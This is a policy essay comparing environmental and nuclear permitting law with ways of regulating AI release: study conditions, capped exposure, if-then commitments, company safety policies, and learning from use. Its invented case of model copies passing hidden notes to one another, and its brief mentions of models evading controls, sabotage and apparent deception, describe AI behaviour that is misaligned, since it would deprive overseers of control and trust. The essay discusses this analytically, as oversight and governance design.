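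California's official CEQA guidelines now let an agency work out the details of a protective measure after approval if settling them earlier is impractical. The agency must commit itself to the mitigation, adopt specific performance standards, and identify the kinds of action that could feasibly meet them. Courts had already allowed some deferral. CP&DR, a newsletter on California planning law, describes a case in which a county approved a project before settling the final design of a stream channel. The court upheld the approval because the county had a reasonable basis to assume the structures in the stream would work.

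The court reached the opposite result in *King and Gardiner Farms v. County of Kern* (2020). Kern County, the centre of California's oil industry, had adopted an ordinance to speed up permits for new wells. Its environmental report accepted that the wells would significantly affect water supplies. The proposed remedies included reusing more of the water that comes up with the oil, as far as feasible, and having the largest industrial users plan further savings later. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the water measures improperly delayed either choosing a remedy or carrying it out. The county had also formally declared that the project's benefits outweighed its remaining harms, but the approval was still invalid because the report had disclosed too little about the measures.

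An instruction to reuse water where feasible sets no numerical standard for drillers to meet. A fixed limit on each operator's use of good-quality water, with reuse as one way to meet it, would have had a better chance in court. The regulator in the hypothetical AI case could likewise prohibit copies of the model from passing one customer's data to another, name two technical ways to prevent it, and leave the choice between them until after approval. A promise to study the notes and take "appropriate measures" would fail the California test. Any condition based on the other official's unease would also fail, because a regulator can't write a performance standard for an unidentified harm.

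### A narrower role for the federal courts

The conservation group that won *Babbitt* might find the case harder to win today because of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). In that case, a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found that the statement did not adequately analyze the drilling and refining the railway would encourage, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent.

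Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion told courts to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of a review. An agency does not have to examine the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells elsewhere. A flawed review does not necessarily invalidate a project's approval, at least where there is no reason to think a fuller one might have led the agency to reject the project.

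The decision did not overrule *Babbitt*, in which the agency had prepared no full statement. But a court reading an assessment full of "unknowns" would now probably give more weight to the agency's own view of how much study was enough. NEPA has also always required an agency to study the consequences of a decision but not to choose the less harmful option, so even the winners of *Babbitt* gained only a study and a pause while the service carried it out. CEQA goes further by requiring public agencies to adopt feasible mitigation.

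### The reactor outside Detroit

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission gave the Power Reactor Development Company a permit to build, but not to run, the Fermi 1 reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed, and was cooled by liquid sodium. The Commission's own safety advisers had warned that year that they lacked the information to be confident it could operate there without danger to the public. Several unions objected on behalf of their members. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, records that the Commission affirmed the permit in 1959 and that an appeals court then set it aside.

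The U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Writing for the majority, Justice William Brennan read the law as creating two steps. To allow construction, the Commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. Before allowing operation, it would have to make a positive finding that the public had adequate protection. The unions feared that money already spent would sway the second decision. The majority answered that the company was building at its own risk and might lose everything, and that a court could not assume the Commission would exceed its powers.

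Justice William O. Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. Douglas argued that the Commission had to resolve safety before construction started, because the statute treated a construction permit as a kind of licence and its only requirement for a safety finding was in the section on licence applications. He also doubted that the Commission would make the second decision afresh. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, the momentum is on its side rather than the public's. He attributed this both to the company's wish to save its investment and to any agency's reluctance to be responsible for an expensive plant that nobody can use.

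The earlier worked example can illustrate Douglas's worry. If money already spent lowered the chance of acting on a bad result from 50 to 30 per cent, the study would avoid about 16 units of harm instead of 27. Brennan's answer is, in effect, that the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

The Commission licensed the reactor for low power and then, at the end of 1965, for high power. In October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium, and part of the fuel melted. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. No abnormal release of radiation reached the surroundings. The company restarted the reactor in 1970 after repairs and closed it for good in 1972.

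Douglas could have pointed out that the Commission twice allowed the plant to operate and a serious accident followed. The majority could have replied that the company raised the power in steps, the shutdown worked, and the accident did not harm the public. Neither point shows whether the money already spent influenced anyone, because nobody knows what the Commission would have decided if the plant had been designed but not built.

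*Power Reactor* conflicts less with the environmental cases than it first appears to. The company still needed permission to operate the reactor, which it could not get without a finding of safety. In Glacier Bay, by contrast, the extra ships were already sailing, and in Taranaki the company would have held its consent before the monitoring began. The nuclear precedent therefore supports leaving questions open only while the project still needs a second approval before it can endanger the public.

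### Moving the burden to AI developers

In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and colleagues propose that companies working on high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. The evidence could include how a model behaves, what researchers can learn from its internal workings, and how the company trained it. It could also cover the company itself, such as its information security and ability to respond to emergencies.

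The affirmative safety proposal differs from a study condition when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the three-month study of five hundred copies ends with a report that the notes are "of unclear significance". If the permit required only a study, the company has met its terms and can release the model. Under the affirmative safety proposal it cannot, because it has not made its case that the model is safe.

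The proposal relies on the developer for much of the evidence, as the county relied on Miller for hydrology studies in Gualala. The California court objected because the county had delegated its judgement as well as the work. The same objection would apply to an AI regulator that accepted a developer's conclusions without having the staff to check them.

Wasil and colleagues would apply the requirement to development as well as deployment, and a comparison with Fermi 1 helps to explain why. A half-built reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so the public was safe from that danger during construction. The gap between building and operating is smaller for AI, because a company's staff can use a model, or a thief can steal it, as soon as training is complete. A regulator that demanded proof only at release would already have allowed some of the risk.

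Some people conclude that development should stop until proof is possible. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and argued that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, calling for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, lasting until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

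One objection is that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. The AI Security Institute has doubts about certifying any model as safe, so a rule that required certainty would stop every frontier release. Supporters of the 2025 statement would accept that description, since they openly ask for a prohibition. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who presents the same standard as an ordinary licensing rule.

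Glazebrook faced a version of this objection in the seabed case, where the worry was that companies might never get permission to discharge waste at sea if the statute forbade material harm from pollution. She answered that applicants can either show that a discharge is harmless in itself or accept conditions that keep the harm below the forbidden level. Similarly, an AI company that could not show its model was safe for two million users might be able to show that it was safe for a hundred hospitals, with no internet access and a working shutdown procedure. Wasil and colleagues also ask for risk below a threshold rather than no risk. These replies help much less with a model that might evade its controls, or with a danger nobody has thought of.

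If no developer could show that a system is safe, the regulator has to decide whether banning it is worth the cost. In the worked example, one model in ten is harmful, and holding back a harmless one costs 200 units. If no developer can pass the test, the regulator holds back all ten models, at an average cost of 180 units each. The table compares this with the other policies for two sizes of harm and includes the costs of the study itself.

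| Policy | Expected loss if a harmful model does 1,000 units of harm | Expected loss if it does 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a study | 100 | 1,000 |
| Study first, with the earlier error and response rates | 88 | 745 |
| Release nothing | 180 | 180 |

On these invented figures, a ban is the worst of the three policies for the smaller harm and easily the best for the larger one. It becomes better than the study when the harm exceeds about 2,260 units. Much of the dispute over halting development is therefore about how likely and how large the worst outcomes are, which can't be settled by assigning a legal burden of proof. The figure of 180 would be higher if refusal didn't prevent all the harm.

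A temporary ban also needs stated conditions for lifting it. If developers believe that no evidence would be enough to lift it, they have little commercial reason to pay for safety research. Broad scientific consensus is hard for a single company to achieve, because it depends on what thousands of other people believe. A numerical limit on risk gives a developer a more definite target, but only if the regulator can specify how to measure that risk.

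## The case for conditions with thresholds fixed in advance

Some people accept that a study alone protects no one, but still think a regulator can approve some things it does not yet understand. They consider a required study a safeguard if the permit also limits exposure while the study runs and states in advance what will happen if the result is bad, unclear or late.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much harm each addition prevents. A study that reported a year after release left 91 of the 100 units of expected harm, 70 of them from the period before the results arrived. Suppose the regulator caps use at a tenth of its normal level until it has accepted the results. The early harm falls from 70 units to 7, and the total from 91 to 28. If the permit also fixes the response to a bad result, and this raises the chance that someone acts on it from 50 to 90 per cent, the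 total falls to about 21.

These figures assume that harm rises in proportion to use and would still be detectable among the smaller group of users. Most of the gain comes from the cap and would occur without a study. The cap also withholds nine-tenths of the model's benefits for a year. The study matters because it gives the regulator grounds for lifting or keeping the cap.

### Salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds

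In *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited* (2014), the Supreme Court of New Zealand set out a careful test for such conditions. New Zealand King Salmon wanted to open nine fish farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a network of sea-flooded valleys at the northern end of the South Island. Fish waste adds nitrogen to the water, and nitrogen feeds algae. A board of inquiry thought a full shift to nutrient-rich water would be "an ecological disaster", though most of the experts considered such a shift unlikely.

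The company had modelled the effects of its initial feed levels, but not of the levels it hoped to reach, which were almost twice as high. The board called this gap "astonishing" but still approved four farms. A campaign group, Sustain Our Sounds, appealed. When the court ruled, only three farms were still under appeal, because a companion judgment had stopped the fourth.

The board had relied on adaptive management, in which an operator starts small, monitors the effects and adjusts the activity in response. The Waitata farm could begin with 3,000 tonnes of feed a year. It could add up to 1,000 tonnes at a time, but only after at least three years at the existing level with every environmental standard met and no significant rise in enrichment (the build-up of nutrients and waste). Reaching the 6,000-tonne ceiling would therefore take at least nine years.

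Justice Glazebrook, writing for the court, held that an authority must first have enough evidence to be reasonably sure that adaptive management will reduce the uncertainty and control the remaining risk. She quoted an Australian judge's warning that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach. The authority then considers how serious the harm could be, how important the activity is, how much is unknown, and how far the conditions would reduce both the risk and the uncertainty. The court called this last point vital and judged it by four factors that the board had listed.

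One was good baseline information. Without a record of the water before the farms opened, nobody could tell later whether the farms had changed it. The experts agreed that the existing record was inadequate, and the court said an authority would normally need an adequate one before starting. It accepted the plan because the company had to fill the gap before any fish arrived. Monitoring would last one or two years, and the company could not put any structure in the water until the Marlborough District Council had approved the resulting report. The consent would lapse after three years if the council never approved the monitoring plan, so the council could stop a farm by doing nothing. In Taranaki, by contrast, the monitoring plan would have counted as certified if the authority had not responded.

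The conditions also had to provide effective monitoring, with suitable indicators. Each year, a person independent of King Salmon would report on chemical and ecological measurements, a peer review panel would check the report, and the council would decide whether to allow more feed.

The thresholds also had to trigger a remedy before the damage went too far, and the scheme was less complete on this point. Nutrient levels in the Sounds vary so much naturally that one expert wanted three years of monitoring before anyone set numerical limits for water quality. The board therefore fixed the objectives in words and set out a procedure for choosing the numbers later. But it insisted that a significant shift towards a worse state should trigger action, because waiting for the disaster itself would be no safeguard.

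The board also strengthened the required response to a breach. The company had first proposed gathering more information and then perhaps preparing an action plan. The board wanted more immediate action after a large breach, and the final conditions required the company to cut feed or, in serious cases, remove fish. Opponents could still object, as three judges later did in the Taranaki case, that the actual limits would be set after approval, but the salmon board had already fixed the objectives and the council had to approve the limits.

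Finally, people had to be able to remedy the effects before they became irreversible. The board made no explicit finding on this, but the court inferred one from the board's acceptance of the conditions. That is weak support for such an important factor, because the water may not recover even if a company can remove its fish. The court said that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species might rule out adaptive management, while a larger risk of less serious harm might not.

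The court dismissed the appeal. Sustain Our Sounds had also doubted that the monitoring and remedies would work in practice, but the court found that the board made no legal error by relying on people to implement them properly. The judgment therefore supports the design of the conditions but is not evidence of the response probability.

An AI model meets the reversibility factor best while its developer hosts it, since nobody can recall published weights.

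### Chemical limits and crop trials

US law treats new chemicals similarly. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it starts making one. If the agency lacks the information for a reasoned evaluation, section 5(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets it restrict or prohibit the chemical until it has that information. Some of these orders set a production limit. An order might let a company make 100 tonnes in total and forbid any more until the EPA has the results of a particular toxicity test.

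The company can choose when to pay for the test, but it cannot expand production without it. An ordinary promise to do research gives the company a reason to delay, whereas a production limit makes delay expensive. But a company content with 100 tonnes never has to run the test, and its workers keep handling a chemical that nobody has studied properly. An order also binds only the company that receives it, so the EPA needs a separate rule to hold competitors to similar terms.

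The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms relies on a sequence of releases instead of a single quantity. Under its "step by step" principle, a developer gradually reduces containment and increases the scale of release, taking each step only if evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that it can go ahead. A crop might move from a greenhouse to small field trials and then to the market. Selling it requires a separate consent, which lasts at most ten years before renewal and carries a duty to monitor. A member state can provisionally restrict the product if new evidence gives it good reason.

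Authorities judge each case separately, so a developer may not know in advance exactly what result will be good enough. The directive is therefore less precise than a production limit. But it does require a new decision before a developer can reach the market. There was similar protection in the Fermi 1 reactor case, but not in the Taranaki seabed case.

### If-then commitments and the "cannot rule out" rule

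AI developers have adopted a related kind of promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified capability, which acts as a tripwire, the developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay release or further development until it does.

In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model had this ability could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and could keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to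 steal the weights.

Fixing thresholds in advance appeals to people who disagree about when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects it next year is promised protection, and a sceptic can agree to the conditions because they expect to pay for little more than tests.

However, it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and ask them to build a weapon, which no one can responsibly do. Evaluators mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the threshold, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it has crossed it, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Low scores are therefore the most informative results, and evaluators get fewer of them as models improve.

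When a developer cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, it can treat the model as dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes doing this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards against weapons-related misuse and theft of model weights. Its models had passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, treating it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it would help a novice cause severe harm.

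Both companies released their models with added protections. The worked example suggests why the rule is easier to accept when it allows release with such protections. Suppose a study is inconclusive and the chance of harm stays at 10 per cent, for an expected loss of 100 units. Holding the model back would prevent that loss but, as in the earlier comparison, cause another of 180 units on average. Safeguards that block 80 per cent of the harm would prevent 80 units of loss, so they are worth having if they cause a smaller loss than that themselves.

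The rule has not always had such clear consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule this out confidently. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than an earlier one. A strict "cannot rule out" rule would have treated the threshold as crossed once the company could not confidently say otherwise.

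### Redrafting a weak condition

If the regulator in the invented case told the company to "conduct further evaluation of autonomy risks", the company could comply by running one easy test. It would also comply if it ran an excellent study, found something alarming, filed the report and continued as before.

In 2024, Anthropic changed a threshold in its own policy. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously had previously triggered higher safety standards. The company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompted more evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the abilities it first listed did not warrant the stronger safeguards. That may have been right, but the new version required less protection when a model reached the threshold.

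The table turns the regulator's instruction into clauses that it could enforce. The numbers are invented.

| Choice | Clause in the permit | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Evaluators record every test run in which copies of the model exchange information through a forbidden channel. | "Autonomy risks" could mean almost anything. |
| Who measures it | A laboratory that the regulator selects runs the tests and has full access to the logs. The company pays but does not see the tasks beforehand. | The company could choose an easy test or train the model to pass it. |
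| Threshold | The model fails if evaluators record even one such exchange in 3,000 runs. | Officials could argue afterwards about whether a result was serious. |
| Response | After a failure, the company cuts its customers to 500 within 48 hours. It cannot expand until a repaired model passes. | A bad result would otherwise require no action. |
| Default | A missing, late or inconclusive result counts as a failure. | The company could gain by delaying the study. |
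| Exposure meanwhile | Until the regulator accepts a pass, the company serves at most 10,000 customers and blocks shared folders. | Two million copies could do damage before the results arrive. |
| Expiry | Permission ends after 12 months unless the regulator renews it. The limits last as long as the permission does. | A temporary cap could expire and leave the approval in force. |
| Reopening | The regulator can tighten the terms on new evidence, and only the regulator can relax them. Retraining the model or adding tools requires a new test. | The approved model could change, or evidence could emerge after the test. |

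Regulators need to set the threshold and the cap together. If evaluators see no forbidden exchange in 3,000 runs, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the runs are independent and resemble real use. At a rate just below that, two million copies each doing one task a day would produce almost 2,000 forbidden exchanges daily, while ten thousand copies would produce fewer than 10. A regulator that finds 2,000 a day unacceptable needs a test with many more runs or a lower permanent cap.

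The default clause also puts pressure on the regulator, since a slow official could keep a harmless model under the cap for months, and the company might reasonably ask for a deadline. Automatic approval after the deadline would recreate the Taranaki problem. If the regulator misses the deadline, the company should instead be able to ask a court or tribunal to order a decision, with the cap remaining in force in the meantime.

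Short permits burden some activities more than others. The salmon board worried about the long-term effect on water quality but granted 35-year consents, partly because a 20-year term would have cut the return on the investment by a quarter. It relied on the council's power to review the conditions during the term. A developer that replaces its models every few months needs a long permit much less.

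### A risk that nobody has described

The redrafted condition works because an official noticed the notes and could say what to count. A colleague with only a vague sense of danger would have nothing to put in the first row of the table. Companies' published safety frameworks have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

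Karnofsky accepts that the most important dangers may be ones no one has thought of. But he argues in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many different dangers call for the same protections, so tight security around a model's weights might help against a threat nobody had in mind. A cap on the number of customers also limits many kinds of damage without anyone having to identify them first, though it does little if one user could use the model to harm millions of other people.

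Regulators can also choose a broad indicator. The salmon board could watch for a general shift in the nutrient state of the water, so it did not have to predict which species would suffer. For AI, a regulator might count every action that a model takes outside its instructions, whatever the apparent purpose. That would catch some surprises, but only those involving unauthorised actions that somebody records. The trigger may therefore never go off, but the exposure limit still offers some protection when the risks are unknown.

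A threshold can also prove badly placed once people know more. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers conditions that people might have set in 2020, such as pausing if AI appeared to behave deceptively. It argues that models have since met or nearly met those conditions, and that companies should now act as though they had made the commitments. A sceptic could answer that people in 2020 would have set the thresholds too low. Either could be right, so when a company changes a threshold, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing out of a commitment. As Stelling and colleagues point out, this is harder still when companies revise their frameworks without explaining the changes.

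### When a company sets its own conditions

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from the original commitment, which required the company to pause training temporarily if its models grew faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

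One of Anthropic's reasons was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that governments had moved slowly. It argued that some protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a report from the research organisation RAND that describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

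Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report another argument for the change. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a costly pause, the company has a reason not to admit it. This is a problem for the middle view generally, because a stronger fixed response gives whoever loses by it more reason to avoid a bad result. That incentive is also a good reason to have someone other than the affected party do the measuring.

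The new policy keeps the ASL-3 protections and adds public but nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make this case, and its own protections fall short of theirs. An April 2026 update stated that the company also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

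Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will copy the weaker terms without the extra reporting. They add that a report admitting high risk would alarm the public less than a pause.

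Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they thought an open change was better than a promise it would not keep. If they are right, the pledge would have prevented little harm directly, although breaking it would have embarrassed the company.

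King Salmon could not raise its feed limit by rewriting its own consent, even if a rival farm was growing faster. The events of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against relying on conditions that a company sets for itself, but much weaker evidence against thresholds that a regulator enforces. A regulator can bind every developer in its country, which removes part of Anthropic's argument about competition, though it can't bind developers abroad. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, had warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer two years earlier that voluntary promises would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run.

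## The case for learning from use instead of prior approval

The redrafted permit was based on the assumption that officials should hold a model back until somebody has tested it. Several economists and computer scientists disagree. They would let a developer release a model without asking permission, watch what people do with it, and fix it, withdraw it or make somebody pay when harm appears. They accept that AI can cause harm, but they think tests before release are a poor way to find out what the harm is, and that much of the harm from waiting falls on the public.

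### Harm depends on the setting

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, begins with phishing emails. In their small tests, language models wrote persuasive messages tailored to a particular person. Such a message might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the harm is in the attachment, which is not part of the model's input or output. A developer could reliably prevent this misuse only by stopping the model from writing emails at all. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about routine laboratory work.

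If this is right, evaluators can't establish whether a model is safe by testing it in isolation. In the invented case, someone who tested a single copy on an empty computer would never have seen the notes, because that copy would have had no other copy to write to.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

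The argument is also a weaker objection to approval than it seems, because if harm depends on the setting, a regulator can approve a model's use in a particular setting. It could test a hospital's whole transcription system, including the staff who check the doses, instead of the model alone. This would not stop criminals who never apply for approval, and officials can't list every use of a general-purpose model in advance.

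Narayanan and Kapoor still want red-teaming, to give early warning of what attackers can now do so that others can strengthen defences such as email scanners. They would have outsiders lead it, because a developer is better off not finding dangers it can't fix. If it built the best possible hacking tool from its own model, it might discover such a danger and would then have to release the model knowing about it.

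### Harms that appear only in use

Some harms arise from the way people adjust to a technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of work by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market. Students might lose motivation once a model can do their homework, or they might learn more by using it as a patient private tutor. A laboratory could measure how well the model writes essays, but that would not show which effect is larger.

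OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, its term for releasing a series of models and learning from the use of each. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the risks were real but said "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The company has not applied this approach to every danger, since it protected ChatGPT agent against biological misuse without waiting to learn from users.

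Restricted release is a compromise between requiring prior approval and learning from use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave only a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. They say that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release for that reason.

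### What waiting costs

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on release burden toolmakers and ordinary users to stop a few criminals. Some of those users are defending their own systems. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption. The government limited encryption exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

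These examples are only partly reassuring, because Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites, and that AI could again leave schools, hospitals and power grids exposed. They also consider voluntary evaluation before release a fairly mild measure that, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. A delay therefore helps defenders if they can use the model in the meantime, but if nobody can use it, they lose a defensive tool.

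Approval can also protect large companies from competition. A $20 million study (an invented figure) would barely affect a company with $10 billion in revenue but would bankrupt one with $30 million. Guerreiro and colleagues mention the risks that compliance costs stifle innovation and that dominant firms shape the rules in their own interest. A law can exempt small developers from the most expensive duties, but they can still build dangerous models.

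### What would replace approval

Suppose the company in the invented case releases its model to everyone. A design firm finds a rival's price list in its own shared folder and complains. The company must report the incident to the government, which orders it to block shared folders that week, and a court makes it compensate the rival. These remedies don't require anyone to have predicted the leak, but someone must notice it, trace it to the model and have the power to act.

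Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They expect this to be easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account together, and sometimes the attack itself, instead of judging each request alone. In 2024, they had no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked because developers disclosed so little.

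Withdrawal requires a legal power that can be used quickly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make developers report serious safety incidents and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill. A power limited to imminent catastrophic risks would not cover the leaked price list.

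Liability is meant to make developers careful before anyone is hurt, but it is the least finished part of the scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers ought morally to bear some of the cost of misuse, but admit that the law has no way to make them do so, and that nobody yet understands well how to divide responsibility. They most need liability to work for misuse, because their case against relying on model tests is mostly about misuse.

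Liability, one of the tools that would replace prior approval, can also delay good products. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that uncertainty about regulation can discourage innovation, but the finding he cites concerns liability. Patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

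Insurance could fill part of the gap, since an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the product. However, Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related claims from company policies. If the law required coverage and no insurer sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban. If insurers sold it only after testing the model, developers would still need an insurer's approval before release.

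### Does learning require use?

Two economic models lead to nearly opposite advice about how quickly society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology is. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

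In their illustration, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8 per cent. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

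This second result weakens the argument that delay sacrifices benefits. When a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so waiting a few years loses only a small part of them, while a disaster would do more damage. The result holds only when the damage is large. If the harm in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

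Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use it. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of people using AI, so people learn nothing by delaying adoption.

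An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A model yields benefits of 100 a year at full use, but it has a 35 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 300 a year. If it is harmful, releasing it to everyone in the first year always reveals the harm, releasing it to half the users reveals it half the time, and studying it in a laboratory for a year reveals it 60 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected net benefit over two years.

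| Policy | Model can be withdrawn | Model cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 60 | −10 |
| Release to half the users, then to all if no harm appears | 27.5 | 10 |
| Study for a year, then release unless the study finds harm | 37 | 37 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If withdrawal works, immediate release is best, even though its first year has an expected loss of 5. That loss buys information worth much more. On these figures it is worth paying as long as the chance of harm is below 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if nobody learned anything from the first year. (The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper has a sign the wrong way round in the general formula, which would put the limit here at 100 per cent. His conclusion that learning by doing favours earlier release does not depend on the mistake.)

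If full release also exposed the harm only 60 per cent of the time, it would lose its advantage and score 32, five less than the study. The assumption that full adoption reveals everything is strong, because some damage takes decades to appear or is hard to trace to its cause.

Both sides qualify their assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early use might teach something and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans thinks laboratory study suits products that behave the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as drugs and building materials usually do, and he wants it improved because it may be the cheapest way to learn. Whether to test first or learn from use therefore probably depends on the harm. A school system can find out what AI does to homework only by letting pupils use it, but nobody should wait for a biological attack to find out whether a model helps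 people carry one out.

### When the developer can't pay, or doesn't expect to

Liability deters a developer only from damage it can pay for. If a company can pay at most $10 billion and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an alternative to approval. A regulator would make developers test each new system on a small group of users, and developers would be liable for the harm their systems caused. In their model, this came close to the best possible outcome when testing was cheap, even if a company couldn't pay for all the damage. Approval alone did worse because developers would still build systems that were too risky. But the model assumed that a test on a tiny group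 fully reveals the external harm.

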